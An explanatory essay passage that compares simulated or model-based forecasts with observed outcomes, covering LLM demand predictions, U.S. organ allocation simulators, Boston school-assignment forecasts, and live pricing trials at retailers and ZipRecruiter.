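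The models' main advantage was giving round numbers, as people do. If many people bid exactly 10 pesos extra, raising the price from 54 to 55 pesos loses all of them. People do this when asked to name an amount, so the advantage may be smaller in a shop, where customers only accept or refuse the price on the label. The models also had the range of bids, 0 to 100 pesos, which the seller of a new product might not have.

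Training on real data can improve a model's answers considerably. Gui and Toubia fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on their survey data for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The table shows the average error in the purchase probability, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points.

| Training | Prompt gives only the price | Prompt explains the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.532 | 0.397 |
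| Survey answers, with the experiment explained | 0.130 | 0.113 |

An 11-point error is still large for pricing. In the two-price shop, charging £10 earns only £0.20 more per customer than charging £8, while an 11-point error in the purchase rate at £10 changes estimated revenue by £1.10 per customer. Similar errors at both prices would partly cancel, but the survey results do not show how often that happens. The survey also recorded what people said they would buy, without asking them to pay.

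Sales records are a more plentiful source of training data. *MALLES* (2026) reports that further training on real transactions helped models predict which products customers chose, but predicting recorded purchases is easier than predicting how customers will respond to a new price. Huang and Wang's pricing test doesn't show that models can predict that response either, because they scored it with their own model.

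Gui and Toubia also mixed their survey with records of Amazon purchases, which contain no refusals. Adding these records raised the error from 0.134 to 0.233 when neither the training nor the test prompts explained the experiment. When both did, the error was 0.120, almost as low as without the Amazon data. The explanation helped because part of the training data came from random prices. If a shop has only a log like the busy-day shop's, further training gives the model no examples of how customers respond to prices set without regard to how busy the shop is.

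## Simulated allocation rules compared with what happened after adoption

Agencies that allocate donated organs or school places can't easily try a new rule on part of the population. Some instead simulate the rule, adopt it for everyone and keep recording outcomes, so their records show how much the actual outcomes differed from the simulated ones.

### How the organ simulators work

In the United States, committees of the national transplant network write the rules for sharing organs. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the national data under a government contract, simulates their proposals. *Background and Methodology in Simulation Analysis* (Weaver and Pyke, 2023) describes the method. The simulator takes real donors and patients from a past period and shuffles their order of arrival. When an organ becomes available, the simulator ranks the waiting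 patients by the rule under test.

A risk score usually has a large part in that order. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) give the one used for lungs until 2023 in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*:

score = 100 × (*A* − 2*W* + 730) / 1095.

*W* is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year on the waiting list, and *A* is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the first year after a transplant. A patient who can expect 100 days without a transplant and 330 with one scores 79, while a patient who can expect 340 days either way scores 36.

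The simulator then offers the organ to each patient in turn. A statistical model fitted to past offers estimates the chance that the patient and hospital accept, and a random draw decides whether they do. If nobody accepts, the organ goes unused. The liver simulator treats a liver as unused after 225 refused offers. Pyke, Weaver and colleagues chose this cutoff because it gave the share of unused livers closest to the recorded one (*Update and Validation of LSAM*, 2018). In reality, half of the livers that were accepted were accepted within four offers.

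The simulation assigns a predicted survival time to patients who accept an organ. It follows the others through their actual records until they die, leave the list or receive a later offer. Those records end at transplant for anyone who received an organ in reality but not in the simulation, so a model has to predict what would have happened to them without that transplant.

Researchers usually run each rule ten times and average the results. *Increasing Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black and Asian Patients*, which used the kidney simulator, notes that the range across the ten runs reflects variability in the simulation, not in real allocation. All ten runs use the same patients and the same acceptance model, so their results can be very similar and still be wrong.

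Suppose a liver could be offered to a local patient, who would accept it with probability 0.5, or to a sicker patient farther away, who would accept it with probability 0.4. The old rule offers it to the local patient first, and the new rule offers it to the sicker patient first.

| Rule | Local patient receives it | Sicker patient receives it | Nobody receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local patient first | 50% | 20% | 30% |
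| Sicker patient first | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The new rule changes who receives the liver but not the chance that somebody does, so a simulator with fixed acceptance probabilities will tend to predict little change in the total number of transplants. Predicting who gains and who loses is harder.

Weaver and Pyke say that analysts compare the simulated new rule with the simulated old rule, not with the historical figures, and often interpret only the direction of the change. Analysts do this because any error that is the same under both rules cancels in the lift formula.

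### Lungs: the total held steady and the predicted shifts did not appear

Until 2017, a donated lung went first to patients in the donor's local service area. These areas differed greatly in size, and their boundaries reflected history more than medicine. On 24 November 2017, after a court order, the transplant network began giving priority to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital instead.

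*Validating thoracic simulated allocation model predictions for impact of broader geographic sharing* (Lehr, Skeans and Valapour, 2020) compares the registry's simulation of this change with the observed outcomes. The simulation used 6,386 patients from 2009 to 2011, and the observed figures come from 7,601 patients in the year before and the year after the change. Rates are per 100 waitlist-years, or 100 years of waiting added up across patients.

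| Outcome | Simulated, old rule | Simulated, new rule | Observed, year before | Observed, year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 137.5 | 137.0 | 206.9 | 202.5 |
| Deaths on the waiting list | 13.6 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 16.7 |

The simulated transplant rate was 69.4 too low under the old rule and 65.5 too low under the new one. Most of this error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the predicted change was −0.5, compared with an observed change of −4.4. Lehr and colleagues regard both as no meaningful change. The simulated and observed death rates moved in opposite directions, but the confidence limits of the observed rates overlapped.

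The simulated levels were wrong largely because the patient and donor data were old, and the court order left the registry no time to update them. The number of lung donors rose by 41 per cent between 2011 and 2018, and the network revised the lung score in 2015. The simulator also tends to undercount deaths, because it counts a patient who gets a simulated offer before the recorded date of death as having received a transplant.

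Lehr and colleagues call the simulator a reliable predictor of the rule's effect. The unchanged total is weak evidence for this, since the total also stays the same in the two-patient example, which uses made-up numbers. The shifts between groups were a harder test. The simulator predicted slightly more transplants for patients with scarring diseases such as pulmonary fibrosis and slightly fewer for those with obstructive disease, but neither shift occurred. Among patients with scores of 60 or more, it predicted a 15 per cent rise in the transplant rate. The observed rise was 11 per cent and not statistically significant. The simulator predicted no change at hospitals that do fewer than ten lung transplants a year, but the rate there fell. Only 152 patients were on those hospitals' lists, however.

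*Simulation vs. Reality*, an earlier abstract by Skeans, Pyke and colleagues (2019), also found that the observed rates resembled the predicted pattern but did not match it exactly. Both checks compare two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so other changes between the two years could have hidden small effects of the rule.

### Livers: the right direction and the wrong size

In June 2013, a rule called Share 35 gave the sickest liver patients priority for livers from anywhere in their region. It applied to patients who scored 35 or more on the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which measures how urgently someone needs a transplant. The table shows figures from *Historical Comparison of Projected and Observed Liver Transplants* by Pyke, Schladt and colleagues (2015) for the years before and after the change.

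| Outcome | Simulated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Livers shared within the region | 28.6% → 33.5% | 20.4% → 31.8% |
| Recovered livers that nobody received | 9.3% → 8.9% | 10.1% → 9.5% |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years, scores of 35 or more | 862 → 1,258 | 1,085 → 1,478 |
| Deaths per 100 waitlist-years, scores of 35 or more | 105 → 100 | 157 → 143 |

The simulator correctly predicted the direction of all four changes. Its predicted rise of 396 in the transplant rate for the sickest patients almost matched the observed rise of 393, although the predicted increase was 46 per cent and the observed increase was 36 per cent. It predicted less than half of the increase in regional sharing and about a third of the fall in the death rate.

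*Liver Simulated Allocation Modeling* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2018), a fuller comparison, also found that the simulator predicted the direction of change correctly but not its size. The simulator underestimated the number of transplants and overestimated both waiting-list deaths and the growth in sharing. In the 2015 comparison, it instead underestimated deaths and the growth in sharing, perhaps partly because the 2015 death rates cover only the sickest patients. Either way, the simulator's errors vary too much to correct for. The 2015 comparison also used a 2014 version of the simulator, run after Share 35 had taken effect, so it did not test a forecast made in advance.

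After Share 35, hospitals also accepted a smaller share of offers for the sickest patients in every region, according to *Share 35 changes in center-level liver acceptance practices*. The fall was larger in most regions that had not shared livers widely before, and the quality of the livers they turned down did not noticeably change. In the two-patient example, suppose the sicker patient's hospital receives more offers under the new rule and becomes choosier, and its chance of accepting falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The sicker patient then receives the liver 25 per cent of the time, the local patient 37.5 per cent, and nobody 37.5 per cent. With acceptance fixed, the simulator would have predicted 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

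The acceptance model can also be wrong about distance. Akshat, Gentry and Raghavan (2024) point out in *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* that its data come from a time when livers were not widely shared, which made distance more strongly related to acceptance. The simulator has to predict how hospitals will treat distant offers from records of a system that made few of them, much as a shop might have to predict demand at a price it has never charged.

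Pyke, Weaver and colleagues used one national average for acceptance, partly to avoid fitting the habits of particular hospitals too closely. They then compared simulated and recorded results across the local service areas, where a perfect match would give a slope of 1. The slope was 1.02 for the number of transplants but 0.73 for the median MELD score of the recipients. The number of transplants is easier to match than the choice of patients because it depends mainly on supply.

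An average fitted mostly to adults may describe children poorly. A 2021 study led by Nicholas Wood found that the liver simulator does not effectively predict decisions about offers for children. A committee has little reason to rely on the simulator's forecast of how a rule would affect children, even if the simulator matches the national totals.

### Hearts: hospitals responded to the new rule

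In October 2018, the network replaced its three urgency tiers for adults waiting for a heart with six. A patient's tier depends largely on their treatment. For example, a patient on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs can enter the top tier, and one with a balloon pump in the aorta can enter the second. Hospitals can ask for an exception for a patient who does not meet the criteria.

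After adoption, hospitals listed over 25 per cent of candidates in the top two tiers, because they changed treatments and sought more exceptions. Planners had expected about 6 per cent, the share there would have been if hospitals had gone on treating and listing patients as before. A place in those tiers therefore gave much less advantage than the rule's designers intended, and the urgent patients they had in mind faced over four times as much competition.

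A simulator that replays past patients gives them the treatments in their records, so it will reproduce the 6 per cent however accurately it models offers and survival. Patients' medical needs may be exogenous, but their tiers also depend on the treatments hospitals choose. More years of records under the old rule would not help, because hospitals had no reason to respond to the new tiers until those tiers existed.

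### Whether to simulate a change in behaviour

Blandon and colleagues (2024) tried to bring the liver simulator closer to current practice. They increased the number of donors and the number of times a liver could be offered before it counted as unused. They also changed the acceptance model so that hospitals accepted more livers from nearby donors and from donors whose hearts had stopped, and fewer of the offers made early in the list.

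The registry replied in an editorial by Wood, Weaver and colleagues (2024), *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system*. They explain that the registry's own studies change only the allocation rule because nobody can reliably predict future technology, patients or acceptance habits, and because changing several things at once makes it hard to tell what caused a result. They also object that Blandon and colleagues raised the number of donors without updating the mix of donors or the waiting list, and changed the acceptance coefficients without justifying the amounts. Wood and colleagues would have built new donor and patient files from recent records and fitted a new acceptance model to them.

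They recommend five steps for any simulation study:

1. Define the question and the measures that will answer it.
2. Design the component models for that question. A study of urgent patients, for instance, should consider urgency as a predictor of acceptance.
3. Show how well the components, separately and together, reproduce a recent period.
4. Use those results to set limits on what the study can claim.
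5. Stay close to the observed system, and treat results that assume future changes as speculative.

Wood and colleagues add that the results are estimates of what would have happened in the past period under a different rule, not predictions of the future.

The criticism of the adjustments seems fair, because the results depend on the guesses used to change the coefficients. But assuming that behaviour stays fixed is also a guess, and for hearts it was a poor one. The third step would not have revealed this, because a heart simulator could have reproduced the years before 2018 perfectly and still put 6 per cent of patients in the top tiers. A committee choosing a rule needs to know what will happen after adoption, however the registry describes its results.

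When a new rule might change how hospitals regard travel, Weaver and Pyke, who both work for the registry, suggest running the simulation with the historical acceptance model and again with two extreme ones, in which distance matters a great deal or hardly at all. If the new rule is better in all three runs, the committee doesn't need to know which model is right. Otherwise, it knows which behaviour to monitor. Analysts could have done the same for hearts by moving different shares of patients into the top tiers.

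### The 2023 lung score and the newer simulators

In March 2023, a single points score replaced the fixed geographic boundaries used to allocate lungs. According to Valapour and colleagues, the score gives points for medical urgency, expected survival, short travel, access for groups such as children, and blood type and other biological traits that make a patient hard to match. Blood type matters because patients with type O can accept only type O lungs, which patients with other types can also accept.

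The old simulator, with its points for blood type, predicted that the new score would raise type O patients' share of transplants from 45.6 to 51.1 per cent. Cleveland Clinic's *New Transplant Simulation Model Framework Addresses Limitations of Current Models* reports that their share fell from 46.5 to 39.0 per cent in the six months after the change. Shin and colleagues write that the network later adjusted the weights to restore fairness. This is the clearest exception to the finding that simulators at least predict the direction of change correctly, and type O patients make up nearly half of the waiting list.

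Physician's Weekly reported that the old simulator, run with patients from 2018 and 2019, had also predicted 36 to 47 per cent fewer deaths on the waiting list across six versions of the new score. This prediction is harder to check, because the death rate had already been declining for a decade and the new score applied for less than ten months of 2023. Shin and colleagues put the rate at about 13.3 deaths per 100 patient-years that year, a fifth below the 16.7 that Lehr and colleagues observed in the year to November 2018.

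The Cleveland Clinic page describes a new simulator, COMET-Lung, which generates artificial donors and patients from statistical models instead of reusing past ones. According to *Creating synthetic populations in transplantation*, this lets researchers change the population to reflect new treatments, wider eligibility or new ways of preserving organs, which they can't do by resampling old records. Averaged over 1,000 runs, COMET-Lung came close to several outcomes from 2018 and 2019, with 1.25 transplants per waitlist-year against an actual 1.26, and 0.162 deaths against 0.170. It was less accurate on travel distance, with a median of 202 nautical miles against 165.

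For the 2023 change, COMET-Lung simulated a fall in the type O share from 45.1 to 37.1 per cent, very close to the actual fall. This is better evidence than the match to 2018 and 2019, because the simulator had to model a new rule. But its developers published the result in 2024, when the actual fall was already known, so it shows that the simulator can reproduce the change, not that it would have predicted it for the committee in advance.

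The Modular Lung Allocation Policy Simulation Model (MoLAPS), which Shin and colleagues published in November 2026, returns to using real patients and donors, with 10,279 candidates and 8,289 donors from 2017 to 2019. When the simulation passes over a patient who received a lung in reality, it looks for a similar patient who never received one and lived longer on the list, and copies that patient's later history. Its main practical advantage is speed. It simulates a year 100 times in less than three minutes, while the old simulator would take about 45 minutes.

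Shin and colleagues tuned six settings, five in the acceptance model and the maximum number of offers, until the simulation matched four recorded quantities, including the number of unused lungs and the number of patients still waiting at the end. The tuned simulation produced 7,345 transplants, compared with 7,352 real ones. This match is weak evidence of accuracy because every set of lungs in the simulation is either transplanted or unused, so matching the number of unused lungs also fixes the number of transplants. The number of deaths is a better check because it was not a target. The simulation produced 507 deaths, and 516 were recorded.

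The match was weaker on records from 2016, when the old service areas still applied. With the settings from 2017 to 2019, MoLAPS simulated 276 waiting-list deaths against 163 in the records, and 2,149 transplants against 2,222. Shin and colleagues expected some mismatch because the simulator follows the later rule, and they call this a test of robustness, not a definitive validation. They have not yet compared a MoLAPS forecast of a new rule with the actual outcome. MoLAPS's speed also creates a risk, because a committee that searches thousands of possible scores for the best simulated result will run into the optimiser's curse, and none of the tuning corrects for that.

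### Boston's schools: a forecast published in advance

In 2013 Boston was considering several plans to send young children to schools nearer their homes. The city then had three zones, and families ranked the schools in their own zone, along with any within a mile. The mayor and the school district asked two economists, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi, to forecast the effects of each plan. The city adopted one that gives every address its own list of schools, based on distance and on tiers set by test results. Pathak and Shi compare their forecasts with the outcome in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2017). For a typical child entering K1, the year before kindergarten, the new list kept nine schools, dropped 16 and added about three.

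Pathak and Shi published their method and forecasts before they had any data on families' choices under the new plan. They note that even a researcher who never looks at the new data may hear how a reform turned out and unconsciously adjust the model. COMET-Lung's comparison had no such protection. (Their more complex model took too long to fit, so those forecasts came later, but they had fixed its form in advance.)

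The software that assigns places is easy to simulate. Each child applies to the first school on the family's list. Schools provisionally keep the children with the highest priority, using a lottery to break ties, and reject the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until there are no new applications. Families gain nothing by misstating their preferences, so Pathak and Shi assumed the lists showed their true preferences. They could rerun the procedure exactly, so they had to forecast only the applicants and their lists.

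To predict the lists, they fitted a logit model. It gives each school a value *v* for each child, based on the school itself, the distance, whether a sibling attends and other facts. The chance that a family prefers school *j* to all the others on offer is

exp(*vⱼ*) / Σ exp(*vₖ*),

where the sum covers every school on the family's list. If a family would choose schools A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the reform removes A, the probabilities for B and C become 60 and 40 per cent. A mixed logit, which lets the importance of distance and other traits vary between families, allows one school to gain more than its proportional share. In Boston the two models performed almost identically, perhaps because the city already had detailed data on each child.

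Pathak and Shi also tested a simple alternative model with no parameters to estimate. It assumes that families rank the child's current school first, then a sibling's school, then a suitable language programme if the child is learning English. After that, it ranks schools by tier and then by distance.

The forecasts covered three outcomes in each of 14 neighbourhoods: a child's chance of getting into a good school if the family wanted one, the average distance to school, and the number of children without a place after the main round. The table shows each forecast's root mean squared error, a measure of its typical error across neighbourhoods. K2 is kindergarten.

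| Outcome and grade | Logit, predicted applicants | Simple rule, predicted applicants | Logit, real applicants | Simple rule, real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to good schools, K1 (points) | 13 | 26 | 5 | 22 |
| Access to good schools, K2 (points) | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| Distance, K1 (miles) | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Distance, K2 (miles) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Children without a place, K1 | 22 | 30 | 7 | 8 |
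| Children without a place, K2 | 41 | 34 | 14 | 15 |

The first two columns contain the forecasts a city could actually have made. The logit was clearly better for K1, but for K2 the simple rule was slightly better on two of the three outcomes. The logit's 95 per cent ranges were also too narrow. For K2, its ranges for access to good schools contained the real figure in only 36 per cent of neighbourhoods, and those for children without a place did in only 14 per cent.

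Pathak and Shi had expected the logit to forecast more accurately than the simple rule in both grades, which did not happen. They based this expectation on a backtest that used 2012 data to forecast 2013, in which the error for K2 access to good schools was 5 points for the logit and 31 for the simple rule.

The last two columns show the errors when the forecasts use the children who actually applied. The logit is then at least as good as the simple rule on every outcome, and usually much better. So the simple rule did well in K2 partly by luck, because its errors about families' choices offset the errors about who would apply.

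Those errors had three main causes. Many more children than expected continued from K1 to K2, because the researchers had misunderstood how the district moves children between programmes. Fewer new children applied, although the number had been rising for years. A different district office had introduced a new language test, which reduced the number of children eligible for English-learner programmes. When Pathak and Shi combined families' actual choices with the predicted numbers of applicants, the error for K1 children without a place was 22, the same as in the original forecast.

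Families' preferences were much more stable. The logit got the first choice of K1 families wrong 54 per cent of the time. Refitting it to choices made under the new plan lowered the error rate only to 49 per cent. Random guessing would have been wrong 93 per cent of the time. The new website displayed each school's tier prominently, but this had little effect. The simple rule implied that more than half of families would put a top-tier school first, but fewer than 35 per cent did.

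The jacket shop could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it knows exactly how customers respond to price, expects demand of 150 at £40, 90 at £50 and 80 at £60, and correctly chooses £60 on that basis. If 30 per cent fewer customers come than expected, demand is 105, 63 and 56. The shop would then earn £4,000 at £40 and only £3,360 at £60. It would have picked the wrong price because it overestimated how many people would come, even though it was right about how they respond to price.

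Pathak and Shi also conclude that Boston might have chosen a different plan with better forecasts. They compared eight plans and counted how often the forecast put a pair of them in the wrong order. The logit misordered 16 per cent of pairs with the earlier applicants and 5 per cent with the real ones, and the simple rule misordered 32 per cent. In one neighbourhood, Allston-Brighton, the forecast ranked the adopted plan above most alternatives for access to good schools in K1, when the plan should have ranked below all of them except the old system.

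Boston adopted only one of the plans, so the correct order in these comparisons is a prediction from the logit refitted to 2014 choices, which serves as an oracle model. The 5 per cent is how often two versions of the same model disagree, so it would not reveal an error that both share. The forecasts for the adopted plan are stronger evidence because the researchers checked them against real families' choices. However, the researchers used the previous year's number of places in both the forecast and the "actual" outcome, so that the city's later changes to capacity would not count as errors.

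### Trains, airline mergers and the dispute over structural models

Pathak and Shi's logit is a structural model, which estimates the preferences behind people's choices and uses them to predict choices in a new situation. The economist Daniel McFadden and colleagues ran a famous early test of this approach in the 1970s. Before San Francisco's BART rail system opened, they recorded how a sample of residents travelled and used a logit to predict how many would take the train, then followed the same people after it opened. McFadden later called the forecasts "quite accurate", particularly compared with the official one, but said the team had been lucky, given how large the standard errors were.

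That team also had to predict who would be travelling. It acknowledged in its report that there was no structural model for such inputs, so it built a representative set of households from census data and projections. In Boston, predicting the inputs turned out to be the weak point. A structural model may describe choices well, but it still needs outside numbers, such as how many people will apply or travel.

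Merger simulations have a worse record. A merger simulation estimates demand for each firm's products, then calculates the prices that would maximise profits once two firms have one owner. Peters (2006) compared such forecasts with fares after airline mergers and found the forecasts inaccurate. They also depend on an assumption about how rival airlines set fares, so an accurate model of passenger demand would not have been enough.

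Angrist and Pischke (2010) drew on this kind of work to argue that many studies of industries forecast the effects of changes from models and simulations "without a clear foundation in experience". They wanted evidence that such forecasts are reasonably accurate, and they preferred research that uses an experiment, or something close to one, to measure the effect of a change that has already happened. They thought economists who favoured simulation did so mainly as a matter of principle.

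In reply, Nevo and Whinston (2010) described a few cases in which researchers had checked merger forecasts against outcomes. They also stressed that a structural forecast should be compared with whatever would replace it. A measured effect applies to the change that somebody measured, and Boston had no past reform like the one it was considering. Waiting for evidence would not have let the city avoid making a forecast, so it had to choose between a model, a rule of thumb and a guess.

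Pathak and Shi included the simple rule because of this argument, and their results partly support both sides. The structural model predicted families' choices better than the rule did, even after a large change in the options. But it was not reliably better at forecasting the outcomes the city cared about until the researchers knew who had applied. Boston was also a favourable setting because families reported full rankings, had little reason to misstate them, and had used school choice for more than two decades.

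In one of a few other successes, Misra and Nair (2011) used a structural model to design a pay scheme for a company's sales staff, and the results after adoption matched the model's predictions. Einav and Levin (2010) supported more studies of past mergers but doubted that the result of one merger would carry over to another. The organ simulators give some reason for the same doubt. The lung simulator correctly predicted that the 2017 change would have little overall effect, but for the next major change to the lung rules, it predicted a gain for type O patients, who instead lost ground.

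## Live pricing trials compared with offline estimates

Unlike a transplant network, which has to adopt a rule for everyone before it can see the result, a retailer can change prices for some products or some customers and leave the rest alone. If its analysts also estimated the gain beforehand, they can compare that estimate with the result of the trial. Such pairs of figures are rare. Loh and colleagues complain that proposals for pricing discounts often have no live test, and some of the best-known live tests have no published forecast of the gain.

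### Higher prices at Rue La La

Rue La La sells designer clothes in online events that last one to four days. Staff used to set each price at cost plus a fixed percentage, or lower if a rival was selling the same item for less. The system in *Analytics for an Online Retailer* replaced this method with a forecast and an optimiser. The forecast averages the predictions of 100 regression trees. Each tree sorts products by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price is below $100, and predicts the average demand for past products with the same answers. One input is a product's price relative to the average price of competing products in the same event. Raising the price of one sweater therefore changes the forecast for the others, so the optimiser has to price the whole group at once. The optimiser could keep the price set by the old method or raise it by at most $15 or 15 per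 cent, whichever was greater.

For the offline evaluation, the researchers set aside a random part of the sales records from 2011 to mid-2013 and compared six kinds of forecasting model on it. In the largest department, the tree-based models did best on all seven accuracy measures. They also ran the tool on past data, and the results suggested that its price rises would have little or no effect on the number of items sold.

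Neither exercise included sales at the higher prices the tool recommends. Rue La La also sells each new product at a single price for the whole event, so the trees' price estimates came mostly from comparing different products. A $75 scarf may have sold as well as a $60 scarf because it was nicer.

The researchers checked for missing information by correlating the forecast errors with the recorded facts about each product, and found no correlation stronger than −0.11. This is only weak reassurance, because a forecast can pass this check even when information is missing. In the busy-day shop, the fitted line's errors have no correlation with price, because the line is the best fit to the confounded records.

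The live trial ran from January to May 2014. The researchers did not want to annoy customers by showing them different prices for the same item, so they split the products instead. The trial covered about 6,000 products for which the tool recommended a price increase, in about 1,300 groups of competing products. The researchers chose which groups got the higher prices and which kept the old ones, so that the two sets would be similar in price, discount and predicted sales. Because this assignment was not random, some other difference between the sets could explain part of the result.

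| Price band | Estimated change in revenue | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest products | −3.4% | −11.5% to 7.7% |
| Second | 11.4% | 3.9% to 19.2% |
| Third | 12.5% | 1.1% to 23.4% |
| Fourth | 13.7% | 3.4% to 22.8% |
| Dearest products | 23.8% | 5.4% to 47.6% |
| All | 9.7% | 2.3% to 17.8% |

The run on past data had suggested that the price rises would hardly affect sales. In the trial, sales in the cheapest of the five price bands clearly fell, and revenue from them probably did too. A $15 rise is a large share of a cheap top's price, and Rue La La afterwards limited rises to $5 for products under $50. The researchers found no statistically significant fall in sales in the other four bands, although the result for the second-cheapest band only just missed significance.

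Part of the reason is that Rue La La holds so little stock, on average fewer than ten of each size. If it has one dress in a size, and ten people want it at $100 but only two at $110, it sells one dress either way. The price rises might have reduced sales more at a retailer with more stock.

The 9.7 per cent is the median revenue gain across products. For each product, the researchers calculated revenue as a share of what the whole stock would have brought in at the old price. They estimated that the higher prices added 3.9 percentage points to this share, then converted that into a percentage change for each product. Total revenue may have risen by more or less than 9.7 per cent, and the 95 per cent interval reaches down to zero. The researchers roughly estimated that 30 per cent of the gain came from products that the forecast expected to sell out, whose prices staff would probably have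 raised if they had seen only the forecast.

The paper leaves out the detailed results of the run on past data, so readers have no predicted revenue gain to compare with the 9.7 per cent. The offline work and the trial tested different things, and readers can compare them only on whether sales would fall.

### Why ASOS keeps a random hold-out

ASOS measured its forecasts with a weighted error, the sum of all the errors divided by total sales. Its best model scored about 0.53, compared with 0.68 for the best regression and 0.71 for neural networks. Loh and colleagues got these figures by backtesting each model on ten successive five-week periods, which together covered a full retail season. In their earlier tests at a single date, models that looked good often performed very differently later.

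They also used the forecast errors to limit which discounts the optimiser could choose. They calculated the error separately for each depth of discount in each product group and ruled out discounts where it exceeded 0.55. In one group, the error was 0.84 at the smallest discount and about 0.44 at medium ones, so the optimiser could not choose the smallest.

After deployment, the live error at three promotions was close to the offline error. Loh and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that the system makes money, because both errors cover only the discounts that ASOS actually gave. They instead measure the gain with a random hold-out of discounted products.

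The hold-out gets its prices from a system called Ithax, which has no demand model. Ithax calculates how many weeks a product would take to sell out at its current rate and gives slower sellers deeper discounts. It excludes products that sell so slowly that a discount is unlikely to help. It then adjusts the discount bands until the whole promotion meets the financial targets.

In the live test, staff chose products and prices by hand for half of the promotion's budget, and Ithax chose the products for the other half. Promotheus, the demand-based system, adjusted the prices of a random half of Ithax's products, and the rest kept Ithax's prices.

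| Comparison of profit per product | Difference in medians | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Promotheus over Ithax | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Ithax over staff | 79.3% | 27.7% |
| Promotheus over staff | 86.6% | 31.3% |

Only the first row compares randomly chosen groups. In the other two, staff and Ithax had picked different products, so the difference reflects both better selection and better pricing. The paper's headline figure of 86 per cent compares medians in the last row. Comparing means gives 31 per cent.

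Most of the improvement over manual pricing came from Ithax, a simple stock rule. A firm that compared its demand-based system only with its old manual prices could credit the forecast with a large gain when a rule like this would have earned nearly all of it. The paper gives no offline estimate of the profit gain, and ASOS could not have told from low forecast error whether the demand model would raise profit by 3 per cent or 30.

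### A forecast and a trial of the same prices

Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, offer a much closer comparison. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a website that matches employers with job seekers and charges the employers a monthly fee. In September 2015, ZipRecruiter showed each of 7,867 small firms that were new to the site one of ten prices, from $19 to $399, chosen at random. The share that signed up fell from 36 per cent at $19 to 24 per cent at the usual price of $99 and 11 per cent at $399. Sign-ups fell slowly enough that $399 brought in the most revenue per firm tested.

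Dubé and Misra fitted a logit model to these results. Each firm's answers to questions about its business and the job it was advertising gave 133 variables that could affect both its interest in the service and its sensitivity to price. An ordinary fit with so many coefficients would pick up noise, so they used a method that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero. They repeated the fit 100 times with different random weights on the records to measure the uncertainty.

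The model's best single price was $327, with forecast revenue of $39.01 per firm, compared with $25.09 at $99. Setting a separate price for each firm raised the forecast to $46.57, but those prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, and about a quarter of them were above $399, the highest price anyone had seen. Managers did not want to go above $499, and that cap lowered the forecast to $42.21.

In October and November, ZipRecruiter randomly assigned new firms to $99, $249 or a personalised price of up to $499. The forecasts below use the September model and the recorded characteristics of the firms in this trial.

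| | $99 | $249 | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,360 | 1,430 | 2,485 |
| Forecast share signing up | 26% | 15% | 14% |
| Actual share signing up | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Forecast revenue per firm | $25.50 | $38.37 | $41.05 |
| Actual revenue per firm | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |

The revenue forecasts for the new prices were within 2 per cent of the results. The forecast for the old price, $99, was 13 per cent too high, although the uncertainty ranges of the forecast and the result overlap. Lift is measured against revenue at the old price, so this error made the estimated gains too low even though the forecasts for the new prices were accurate. Personalised prices were forecast to bring in 61 per cent more than $99 and actually brought in 84 per cent more. For $249, the forecast gain was 50 per cent and the actual gain was 67 per cent.

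The paper reports a forecast that personalised pricing would raise revenue by 86 per cent and a measured gain of 84 per cent, but the forecast is for uncapped prices, while the trial capped them at $499. The extra gain that the model predicted from prices above $499 was therefore not tested, and it depends on the shape of the logit curve. Personalised prices earned 10 per cent more than a flat $249 in the trial, against a forecast of 7 per cent, but this advantage (*p* = 0.069) is less certain than the advantage of either over $99.

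This setting was favourable for a forecast because random prices removed confounding from the training data, and the trial began within a month of the first experiment, on the same web page. Dubé and Misra also knew which firms had arrived when they calculated the forecasts in the table, much as Pathak and Shi knew the real applicants when they reran their Boston forecast. The result supports a demand model fitted to random prices and used within, or slightly beyond, their range, but it provides little evidence about a model fitted to an ordinary sales log.

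### Store records against random prices

*Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) compares experimental and observational price data from a grocery chain in the American Midwest. The chain drew 389,890 random prices for 409 products at 82 stores over 35 weeks. Each new price was the previous one multiplied by a random number, mostly between 0.8 and 1.2. Another 34 stores went on pricing as usual. The researchers estimated the price elasticity of the same products from both sets of stores, before and during the experiment.

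| Average elasticity | Before the experiment | During the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Stores that received random prices | −2.05 | −0.34 |
| Stores that priced as usual | −1.63 | −1.97 |

Raising a price by 10 per cent cuts revenue by about 9 per cent if the elasticity is −2, but increases it by about 6.5 per cent if the elasticity is −0.34. An oracle fitted to the chain's ordinary records would therefore predict lost revenue from price rises that, according to the experiment, would increase it. A system trained on the same records would never propose those rises. The error is in the opposite direction from the busy-day shop's, perhaps because managers advertise their discounts or time them for weeks when shoppers are already keen to buy.

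Bray and colleagues tried the usual remedies. They controlled for promotions, looked only at changes in the regular price, allowed for three months of delayed response, and used instruments such as wholesale prices and the chain's prices in other stores. None of these closed the gap. Every instrument except wholesale prices gave an elasticity below −1, as textbook theory predicts for a seller that maximises profit. The researchers remark that anyone who found a valid instrument might have discarded it because its estimate would have looked wrong.

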